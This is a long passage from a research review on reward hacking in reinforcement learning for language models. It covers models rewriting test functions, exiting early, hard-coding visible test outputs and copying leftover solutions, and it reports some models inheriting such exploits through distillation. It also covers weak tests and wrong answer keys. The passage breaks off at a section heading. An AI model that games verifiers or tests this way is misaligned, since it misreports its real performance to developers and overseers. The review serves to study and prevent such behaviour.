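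Golechha and colleagues also measured how the documents had changed the models before reinforcement learning began. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents named the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models without the documents. On coding tasks with no hints, the original models never used an exploit, while those trained on the documents did so very rarely. For the Olmo models, even this rare use was enough for training to reinforce.

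Even then, the team had to adjust the algorithm before the models learned from the documents alone. They sampled more answers per group, which makes a rare exploit more likely to appear, and loosened the cap on how much one update can increase an answer's probability.

The GPT-OSS models had learned about the exploits but apparently didn't write them often enough without a reminder in the prompt. The team tested this by accident in one set of runs, when it used the prompt with hints on models that had already trained on the documents. All four models learned to exploit the tests. The result for the largest model is less certain, because the team also reports that it couldn't get that model to exploit the tests consistently. It is unclear why the GPT-OSS models needed the reminder when the Olmo models didn't, but it may be because the GPT-OSS models started from fully trained versions and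 the Olmo models from earlier checkpoints.

The wording of the prompt also affected how quickly the smaller Olmo model learned to exploit the tests. The team compared six versions of the prompt, all with the same loopholes and the same reward for using them. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six, soonest when the prompt encouraged exploits and latest when it discouraged them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared runs that started from one larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, with runs that started from a version of it trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The 103 coding problems had deliberately incorrect tests that correct solutions would fail, and every prompt hinted at the exploits. The version trained on the documents learned to exploit the tests faster and more reliably, and nearly all of its runs were doing so after 10 to 15 steps.

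The documents explained the exploits and also presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in training environments, so the comparison doesn't show which part mattered. Jose and Stastny think that both made the exploits more likely.

Every reinforcement learning run that left the loopholes open included documents, hints or both, so none of these experiments shows what a model does without help.

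### Cheating inherited from another model

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without prior examples of cheating, on a task where they could measure true reward exactly. The policy has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives and can edit two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The policy can pass by solving the problem, by rewriting the check so that it always succeeds, or by changing the numbers or the target. The team measured true reward by checking the answer against the original problem.

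Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were first trained using GRPO alone, and only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at the arithmetic without cheating, even though cheating would have earned a pass on every problem.

The six honest models then went through distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. o4-mini had sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2% of the remaining solutions, or roughly 190, were exploits. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same tests that the exploits had passed.

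After distillation, the six models went through the same reinforcement learning as before.

| Model | Cheating after GRPO alone | Cheating after distillation and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Little or none | Peaked at 80–90% during training |
| Qwen3-8B | Little or none | Peaked at 80–90% during training |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Little or none | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | Little or none | Below 20% |
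| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Little or none | No sustained cheating |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Little or none | Near zero |

The cheating began within 100 steps. It also replaced honest work, because true reward fell in both of the heavily affected models.

In the most informative run, Khalifa and colleagues removed the roughly 190 cheating examples from the distillation data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again in the same way. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and true reward reached about 78%. The model, the loophole and the reward for exploiting it were the same, so the removed examples must account for most of the difference.

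Greater skill at the task probably wasn't enough to keep the model from learning to rewrite the check in that run. The model still failed about one problem in five, and rewriting the check would have passed all of those. An exploit that works on every problem should have spread if the model had sampled it regularly, so the model probably sampled it very rarely or not at all.

#### How many examples it takes

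The Llama results show that a few cheating examples don't affect every model. To find out whether the resistant models had seen too few, the team fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three models learned to cheat, most slowly when 5% of the solutions were exploits.

Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every concentration of exploits. The 5% dataset contained 100 exploits. After training on the original dataset, which contained 190, the same model had stayed below 20%. The share of exploits therefore seems to matter more than their number. However, the original dataset also contained far more honest solutions, which may have discouraged cheating by making the model better at the task.

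The results for Qwen2.5-3B also suggest that honest examples can protect a model. After GRPO alone, without any examples, it cheated in about 60% of test answers. After fine-tuning on the 5% dataset, its cheating rate levelled off at about 19% during training. The two figures come from different measurements, but the gap is large.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that larger models are more susceptible. Their experiments can't establish this, because the difference between the larger and smaller models could come from the training method. They updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but trained only a small set of added parameters for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones.

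#### Which exploit the model inherits

The examples seem to determine the type of exploit as well. After distillation, Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the check, which was one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no examples, always changed the target. In one published answer, it tried several ways to reach 57, failed, ended with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and then changed the target to 175.

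That exploit is close to an honest attempt, because the policy has already done the arithmetic and only has to write down a different target. Rewriting the check departs further from normal work, which may be why the policy needed examples to find it. However, this comparison covers only two models, which differ in size as well as training.

Once a model has learned one exploit, it may be more likely to use others. The team tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them some of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model usually wrote the expected outputs directly into its code instead of rewriting a check. The grading was done by a language model, which had moderate to substantial agreement with human graders. If this result holds up, training in one faulty environment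 could make exploits easier to discover in the next.

### Loopholes that models find by themselves

In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark that Wong, Engels and Nanda published in December 2025, Qwen3-4B solves medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but not that the verifier will use the model's own version if it writes a function with that name. The benchmark uses neither documents nor examples of cheating.

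Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step had 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps, or about 18 times in the first 80 steps. In every run the team observed without a countermeasure, exploits outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps.

The starting rate is well below the about two rewarded answers per step that a pattern needed in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that honest reward was scarce on these harder problems, which strengthens an exploit when it does appear. Another is that the policy could also earn reward by writing a correct solution together with its own test function. Rewarding those answers would have made the policy write test functions more often, and some of those functions would then have passed wrong solutions.

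After training, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own test function. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the model hadn't just memorised "run_tests".

The prompt did help the model in one way, by naming the function it had to replace. Wong and colleagues tried a few alternative prompts, with one run each. When the prompt also explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails, the model still learned the exploit but used it only about 21% of the time. Some of the original effect may therefore depend on the prompt being ambiguous, although one run is weak evidence.

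#### Failed attempts and a second try

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also trained on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole, but their two models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to rewrite the test function in a large share of answers from the first training step. Compilable code earned 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

For roughly the first 10 steps, the models' attempts mostly failed because the new test functions they wrote contained real assertions, which their wrong solutions didn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, but now their functions printed the results instead of checking them, so nothing could fail. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

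Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but a test function with working assertions could also be an ordinary attempt to test the code. They suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what kind of output would pass. A simpler explanation is that some of the rewritten functions happened to print results instead of checking them, and those earned the reward. Under either explanation, the starting frequency that matters is how often the model produces a working exploit, because a policy can attempt an exploit constantly and still rarely produce a version that earns the reward.

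Two further experiments tested whether models returned to the exploit because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. In the first, the team replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still returned to it.

Using easier problems changes more than the amount of honest reward, so the second experiment limited that reward directly. At each step, only a fixed number of correct answers, from 50 down to 10, could contribute to the update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests. The exploit was equally available and earned the same reward throughout, so the limit on honest reward is the best explanation for the timing.

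With medium and hard problems and no countermeasure, Phi-4-mini ended up exploiting the tests in 99.9% of evaluation answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. When Phi-4-mini could no longer alter the tests, it solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% after training in an environment without the loophole.

### What a different starting point changes

The experiments differ in how easily models found these exploits, but models that learned one generally came to use it in most of their answers. Qwen3-4B used its exploit in fewer than one in 1,000 answers at the start and in most of them at the end. In the experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, the runs that learned to exploit the tests reached a rate of nearly 100%, whether or not the model had trained on the documents. The documents mainly affected how many runs reached that rate and how soon.

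That is roughly what the theory predicts for an exploit that works on every task and takes little effort. Models that use the exploit less often at the start take longer to learn it, and a training run that ends before the first successes may show no exploitation. Some of the small Countdown models were exceptions. Their exploitation rates levelled off well below 100%, and were lower when the data contained fewer exploits.

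A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Six of the eight Countdown models did not exploit the verifier during training, although it would have accepted a rewritten check on every problem. Two of those six exploited it heavily when only the data they had seen beforehand was changed.

### Are the seeded models realistic?

One could object that researchers created much of the problem by telling the models how to cheat. Golechha and colleagues trained on synthetic documents without mixing in any ordinary text, so the model saw a far higher concentration of them than it would on the web. The environments are also artificial. Wu and Tang acknowledge that production systems don't normally let a model write to its own tests, and that developers can usually prevent this by restricting its permissions.

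Descriptions of these exploits are now public. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists altered tests and early exits among the known ways to earn reward without fixing the code, and developers may well include papers like it in future training data. Golechha and colleagues argue that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, or may already have.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking by Anthropic's model Claude without demonstrating it. These documents could make reward hacking more or less common. An article that explains an exploit could therefore make it easier for a model to find, while one that says Claude doesn't cheat might make reward hacking less likely.

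Evidence on how much models have already learned from the web is limited. When asked about reward hacking, the open models in the UK experiments mentioned the three exploits at most 7% of the time. Before training, they never used the exploits without hints. Later models may know more, but each has to be tested.

The evidence from distilled data is a stronger reply to the objection. The cheating examples in Countdown-Code came from a commercial model doing the task normally, and they passed through a standard filter. Any developer who distils solutions from a stronger model and keeps those that pass imperfect tests could inherit exploits in the same way. However, the 1.2% figure comes from one teacher model and one task, and a filter with more reliable tests would remove more exploits.

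*Maco-RL* (2026), a report by developers on training their coding agents with a mixture of tasks, also describes models that earned reward by finding reference solutions left in the environment. One retrieved the fix for a bug from the project's version history, and another copied a finished implementation from a build folder. The developers removed these materials and protected the test files from changes. These examples suggest that the most accessible loophole in a realistic environment may be a leftover solution rather than an early exit or a rewritten test. The copied solution has to be different for every task, but the policy can find it the same way each time.

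## Shortcuts whose output changes with the problem but whose method does not

Trigger words, empty answers and early exits let a policy produce the same text for every problem, but an exploit can also spread if only its method stays the same. Training adjusts the parameters that turn a problem into an answer, so it can reinforce a procedure, such as copying something from the prompt, as well as a phrase. Such an exploit can have full coverage even if its answer to every problem is different.

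### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studied an exploit of this kind in SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks the model for a short general rule that explains the labels, written as a small logic program. The verifier runs the program and accepts it if it classifies every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound.

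Here is a small made-up puzzle with two answers that would both pass.

| Train | Colours of its cars | Correct label | Rule: a train with a red car is eastbound | List: train0 and train2 are eastbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | East | East | East |
| train1 | blue | West | West | West |
| train2 | green, red | East | East | East |
| train3 | green | West | West | West |

The list can omit the westbound trains, because the verifier only checks that the program doesn't label them eastbound. The list gets every label right, but it contains no information about what eastbound trains have in common, so it couldn't label a fifth train.

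To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues run the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Suppose train0 to train3 become t1 to t4 and the colours stay the same. The rule still gives the right labels because it depends only on colour. The list fails because the renamed puzzle has no train0 or train2, so the program labels no train eastbound. An answer that passes the original puzzle but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

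Renaming also catches less obvious lists. In one puzzle, GPT-5's answer looked like a rule, but it classified a train as eastbound if the train had any of several cars listed by name. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model put its list in that form.

However, the test would miss a program that describes each eastbound train by its colours and other attributes and joins the descriptions with "or". That program would still be a list, but it would work after the renaming because the attributes don't change.

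Listing the eastbound trains easily meets the conditions for a learnable exploit, because it works on every puzzle and the policy only has to copy the names from the prompt. A more complicated hidden rule is harder to find, but the list is no harder to write, so the shortcut has the largest advantage over finding the rule on the hardest puzzles.

### Which models take the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. They have since added many more models to the online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. The table below shows the number of shortcuts at each level for some models, with the reasoning effort in brackets where it could be set.

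| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano (medium) | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| o3 Mini | 0 | 0 | 38 | 102 | 10% |
| GPT-5 Mini (high) | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini (medium) | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini (low) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

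GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles and found a real rule for only 3%. The ordinary verifier would have accepted both kinds of answer and given it a score of about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%, even though GPT-5 is much more capable.

Shortcuts became more common as GPT-5 Mini spent more effort, even though the model also found real rules for more puzzles. Among puzzles where it found no real rule, the share with a shortcut rose from zero at low effort to 10% at medium and 40% at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra reasoning goes into finding ways to pass the verifier. But more effort didn't always produce more shortcuts in other models. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 Nano produced 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

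In the original study, the models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, never took the shortcut. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but they had to presume which of OpenAI's closed models were trained with it. RLVR isn't sufficient, because two OLMo-3 models trained with it produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning, produced 13. The extra training could be the cause, but 13 answers out of 1,000 are weak evidence.

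Of the leaderboard's 56 entries, 14 show more than three shortcuts, and 13 of those are OpenAI models. Most reasoning models from other developers score zero or close to it, and so does OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 Mini. How OpenAI trained certain models may therefore matter more than RLVR itself, but outsiders can't check which tasks and verifiers it used.

### Training with and without renaming

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, because comparisons between finished models can't show where the habit came from. One copy received its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from a verifier that renamed the objects first. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted about 500 steps.

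With the ordinary verifier, the team also tracked the reward each answer would have earned after renaming, treated here as the true reward. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the true reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

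This is the best evidence that the verifier's error caused the habit, although it comes from one run with each verifier. The result was a plateau rather than a collapse, at least within 500 steps. The late split also suggests that the starting model rarely listed trains, since frequent lists would have separated the two rewards from the start. A run half as long would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

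### Hard-coding the visible tests

A policy can do the same thing in programming tasks by copying the expected outputs of the tests into its code. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the prompt shows two tests, where [1, 4, 6] should give 6 and [9, 2] should give 9. The policy can write a function that returns 6 if the input is [1, 4, 6] and 9 if it is [9, 2]. The next task needs different numbers, but the policy can use the same method of turning every visible test into an "if" statement.

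Jose and Stastny built two loopholes into their environment, hard-coding and the early exit. Code that copied their deliberately wrong outputs passed.

#### What the policy has to see

A policy can earn full reward by hard-coding only if it has the inputs and expected outputs of all the tests that determine the reward. It may find them in the prompt or in a file. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, gives each agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, a test script and a file of test cases. It holds back up to 30% of the cases without telling the agent.

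An agent working in that folder can copy the expected outputs into its code or submit a program that looks them up in the file when it runs. Copying requires different code for each problem, but the lookup could use the same few lines every time, which would make it an input-independent exploit in the strict sense.

Hard-coding mostly fails if the verifier also runs tests that the policy hasn't seen. *X-Coder* (2026), a report on a competitive programming model, describes a manual check of 700 answers that the model wrote after reinforcement learning. Of these, 56 contained memorised sample inputs and outputs, and another 4 gave a constant or similarly empty guess. All but one of these 60 answers failed every hidden test. The exception also contained a correct general algorithm, so the copied samples made no difference.

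Partial credit may be one reason a model keeps a habit that earns so little. The reward in *X-Coder*'s training was the fraction of tests passed. Suppose the visible samples were 3 of a problem's 20 graded tests. A hard-coded answer would then earn 0.15. If the other seven answers in its group earned nothing, standard GRPO would give it an advantage of 2.65. A full solution in its place would have received the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. *X-Coder* doesn't test this explanation.

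#### What it costs

Hard-coding takes almost no skill, but the code gets longer as the tests grow in number and size. A model can easily copy three short examples, but in practice it can't copy a stress test with 100,000 numbers. An early exit needs only a line or two, however many tests there are.

The policy can also attempt a general solution and add the copied cases as a fallback, so that it passes the visible tests even if the general solution is wrong.

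These programs are also hard to count. Khalifa and colleagues note that code can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so their language-model grader looked for copied values or dummy outputs. After the Countdown training, the share of passing HumanEval solutions that cheated rose about as much for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4% to 41%. Increasing a penalty for cheating during that training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's share from 38% to 15%.

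#### When it takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used two loopholes, hard-coding and overwriting the tests, in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. In the hard-coding version, called "Lazy", the verifier runs only the examples shown in the prompt, so memorising them earns the full reward. The paper records the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits.

How often a policy exploited the verifier before training was only a rough guide to when it reached the halfway point. Some policies that started with more exploitation took longer to get there, and runs with identical settings also differed from one another. Sampling more answers per problem made the exploit take over earlier, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. These results combine two kinds of loophole and two small Qwen3 models.

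Renaming trains and running unseen tests both work because they change details that a copied answer depends on and an honest solution doesn't. When only the visible tests count, the policy gets no extra reward for solving the problem instead of copying an answer.

### An error that affects only large numbers

In the examples so far, the method has worked on every problem of the kind the policy trained on. Some verifier errors affect only some of the training problems, but the policy might be able to recognise which ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found one such error by auditing four programs that compare mathematical answers with an answer key.

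Xin gave each program wrong answers that differed from the correct value by one. Three programs rejected all of them. The fourth rejected them when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. This program first compares the two answers as text and then as numbers, with a relative tolerance of 0.0001. An answer of 10,001 passes when the correct value is 10,000 because it is off by exactly that proportion, while an answer of 101 fails when the correct value is 100 because it is off by 1%.

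Overall, the program accepted 206 of the 1,287 off-by-one answers (16%). The error probably affects a smaller share of ordinary training problems, because Xin used each distinct correct answer only once, whereas small answers such as 2 or 12 recur many times in a real training set.

#### Could a policy learn to use it?

The policy has no access to the answer key, but it can usually predict from its own working whether the answer will be large. It could behave differently on problems with large answers, so the gain from the exploit should be compared with the policy's mean reward on those problems alone, as with other recognisable classes.

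A policy gains little from off-by-one mistakes. Suppose one problem asks how many whole numbers there are from 12 to 60, including both ends, and another asks the same about 12,000 to 60,000. The correct answers are 49 and 48,001. A policy that subtracts and forgets to add one answers 48 and 48,000, and the verifier rejects the first answer but accepts the second. The policy learns from the small problem to add one. The verifier also accepts the answer to the large problem when the policy adds one, so learning an exception for large numbers would bring no extra reward.

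Rounding could earn more reward. The tolerance is relative to the answer, so for a correct value of one million the verifier accepts anything within 100. Rounding to five significant digits is always close enough. On a long multiplication, a policy that often gets the last few digits wrong could earn more by estimating the leading digits and filling in zeros. That method would work on any large calculation, and it might be easier than exact arithmetic. It would not help on problems where an approximate answer is as hard to find as an exact one.

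The most likely damage is therefore a loss of precision on large answers, not a general collapse. Honest methods still earn full reward there, and careless ones still lose reward on problems with small whole-number answers. But no training run has tested this, since Xin audited the programs without training a model on them. The closest evidence comes from the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Their strictest near-miss verifier had the same tolerance of 0.0001, and an instruction-tuned model trained with it reached a plateau. In that experiment, the model could use the tolerance on nearly every problem because the answers were decimals. A direct test would mix small and large whole-number answers and measure accuracy on each group separately, to see whether the policy becomes less precise only where the verifier allows it.

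## Weak tests and wrong answer keys that err on single problems

Some verifier errors affect only a single problem, such as tests that miss a particular bug or an answer key with the wrong number for one maths problem. In the earlier calculation, 500 faulty keys produced many false positives but no habit in the model.

The best evidence from real training comes from Zhang, who compared a widely used set of weak tests with a stricter one. Rajan had already found that public coding environments often accept wrong solutions, but hadn't trained a model in those environments.

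### The same tasks with weak and strict tests

Zhang used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each, which can easily miss a bug. A separate project, EvalPlus, has generated about 105 extra tests per task.

Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some for answers that passed the original tests and others for answers that passed the extra tests. All other settings were identical. Each version ran for 400 steps on each of five random seeds, with eight answers per task and no KL penalty. Zhang then used the extra tests to measure both versions on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark. Zhang repeated the whole experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

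Zhang preregistered the main questions and thresholds, fixing them in writing before collecting the data, and labels the results of those planned tests confirmatory. Results from analyses chosen later are exploratory and deserve less trust, because someone who tries many analyses will find some striking results by chance.

### More training reward, but little difference on new tasks

In the Qwen runs, the original tests accepted 58.8% of the training answers from the policy trained with them, while the extra tests accepted 50.4% from the policy trained with the extra tests. False positives, here meaning answers that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, account for this 8.37-point gap. They made up 8.8% of all answers in the runs with the original tests, and about 15% of the rewarded ones.

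In the main confirmatory result, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks. The 95% upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The bound was also below 1.5 points for the other two models.

The choice of held-out tests probably doesn't make the damage look smaller than it is. These tests came from the same project as the extra training tests, so any quirks the two sets share should have favoured the models trained on the extra tests.

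However, both versions improved only slightly, so there was little gain for weak tests to reduce. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The runs were also small. Zhang's counts imply 16 answers to two tasks per step, or 6,400 answers per run. The result is good evidence that these weak tests did little damage in a short run, but a model with more to learn might lose more.

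### Half of the false positives were real bugs

The extra tests have faults too, so a program that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs against written rules, which a human reviewed for each task. In this exploratory analysis, 47.57% of these programs were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because most of the false positives come from relatively few tasks.

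Many of the others failed because of the extra tests. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The program that EvalPlus used to generate the expected outputs had a bug, so they were wrong in 48 of the 102 extra tests. For example, the expected output for "Aaa" was 0 instead of 1. Another task specifies whole-number inputs, but three of its extra tests use decimals. Some programs were correct but too slow for the largest inputs.

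Zhang's estimate fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the review found more faults of this kind. The final figure implies that about 4% of all training answers were wrong programs that earned a reward.

The small gap on new tasks is between models trained with two imperfect verifiers, since the extra tests rejected some correct programs. A correct verifier might have produced a better model than either, although only a minority of tasks had faulty extra tests.

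### An audit of 16 answers per task

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each task from the starting model and ran the original and the extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is how often an answer that passes the original tests fails the extra ones. If 10 of the 16 answers pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%.

This audit predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training. Zhang found a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical order) between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded answers that were false positives. The correlation was 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives on the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

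| Result | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Confirmatory |
| Difference in false-positive share, leaky minus clean tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Confirmatory |
| False positives that were truly wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |

The Llama figure in the last row is the least reliable, because Zhang reviewed those answers less thoroughly.

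The audit needs no training, but it needs a stricter set of tests for comparison, and a developer who has such a set could train with those tests. The audit is more useful for deciding which tests to repair first, because the 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of the false positives. A developer would still have to check the extra tests as well as the originals.

Sixteen answers are also too few to show that a task is clean. Training produced false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean, which Zhang attributes to the small number of accepted answers behind those ratings. Including these tasks barely changed the estimated total of false positives, so the audit had found most of the problem.

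### Selection or learning

Zhang argues that these wrong programs come from "selection", in which the weak tests just accept mistakes that the models already made, rather than "learning", in which training teaches the models to write them.

False positives didn't become more common during training, which is the best evidence that the models didn't learn to exploit these errors. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The share was also flat for Llama, and it fell for DeepSeek. In contrast, the policies that learned to write "python" or to overwrite a test function went from using the exploit occasionally to using it in most of their answers.

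For 11 tasks with persistent false positives, Zhang also identified the characteristic wrong output and compared how often it appeared among the models' false positives before and after training. It was at least as common before training on 9 of the 11 tasks, or on 7 or 10 with other ways of combining the three models' results. The kinds of mistake that earned rewards therefore mostly existed before training, although this comparison can't show whether the models made them more often afterwards.

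The task with the most persistent false positives asks whether the brackets in an expression balance. No two of its 55 truly wrong programs were identical, but this is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears. Of the 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs, 2,680 were distinct, so a group of 55 without repeats isn't unusual. Programs with different text can also contain the same bug, and all the false positives compared on this task gave the same characteristic wrong output, both before and after training.

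### Groups that reward only wrong programs

Zhang also argues that when a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass the tests, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the wrong one.

But in some groups, the only rewarded programs are false positives, so all of the positive reinforcement goes to wrong code. Among groups with at least one rewarded answer, this happened in 11.9% for Qwen, 13.7% for DeepSeek and 13.9% for Llama.

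Groups in which no program passed both sets of tests were concentrated on the leakiest tasks. Zhang looked at groups with both rewarded and unrewarded answers. On tasks where every accepted answer in the audit had been a false positive, only 14.9% of these groups contained at least one program that passed both sets. On tasks with no measured leakiness, 98.8% did.

The policy was therefore pushed towards wrong programs in roughly one useful group in eight. One likely reason these programs didn't become more common is that the rewards reinforced many unrelated mistakes, as with the 500 faulty keys. Each task also came up only about three times in 400 steps, so the policy had few chances to learn any one mistake. Meanwhile, the models got better at writing correct programs.

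The effect could have been too small to show up in the sampled answers, so Zhang measured whether training the DeepSeek and Llama models had raised the probability of accepted wrong programs more than that of correct ones. Zhang found no clear difference between programs of similar length, though the test would have missed very small changes.

### Twice as many steps

Zhang ran a preregistered follow-up with new 800-step runs to see whether 400 steps were too few. It covered only DeepSeek and Llama, with three seeds for each set of tests. The main measure was the share of groups in which every rewarded answer was a false positive.

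For both models, this share changed by less than 0.01 percentage points per 100 steps. The 90% interval ran from −0.33 to +0.31 for DeepSeek and from −0.77 to +0.75 for Llama. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run, so they give fairly good evidence against growth. The Llama runs are much less informative because they had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. Correct programs became more common throughout, so stalled training doesn't explain the lack of growth in false positives.

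Zhang also reports a possible sign of harm from an exploratory analysis of the held-out tasks. On the 47 tasks the audit flagged as leaky, the Qwen models trained on weak tests ended 1.60 points behind the others, compared with 0.03 points on the clean tasks. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and the DeepSeek models differed by 1.39 points in the opposite direction, so Zhang doesn't claim that weak tests caused the Qwen result.

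All of this evidence comes from short programming tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. Even the 800-step runs used the same 250 tasks and the same batch size, so each task came up only about six times.

### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Weak tests accept some wrong programs but still reward correct ones. A wrong answer key accepts a wrong answer and rejects the correct one, so it can harm training more, even if the policy never learns an exploit that works across problems.

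Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys made from its own wrong answers. They started from a set of supposedly wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had used, but 8 of the 20 they examined were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. The model Shao and colleagues trained on these keys had still improved a great deal, which had suggested that RLVR could tolerate even entirely wrong keys.

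They therefore asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find keys that matched a valid answer. They removed these keys, which were 16.4% of the total, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They then manually checked 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors.

When 10% of the answer keys were wrong, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean keys. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys and reached 9.8 points when all were wrong.

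Much of that loss was improvement the model failed to make. With one attempt per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong keys still did slightly better than the starting model, though no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model, so it did lose some ability. Training with clean keys increased the number of problems the model could solve.

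Changing the algorithm didn't help much. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO trained with clean keys. One was a correction by Cai and colleagues that adjusts rewards for the verifier's error rates. It failed even when given the true error rates, probably because it treats errors as random, while a wrong key causes the same error every time.

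### Why a wrong key is worse than a weak test

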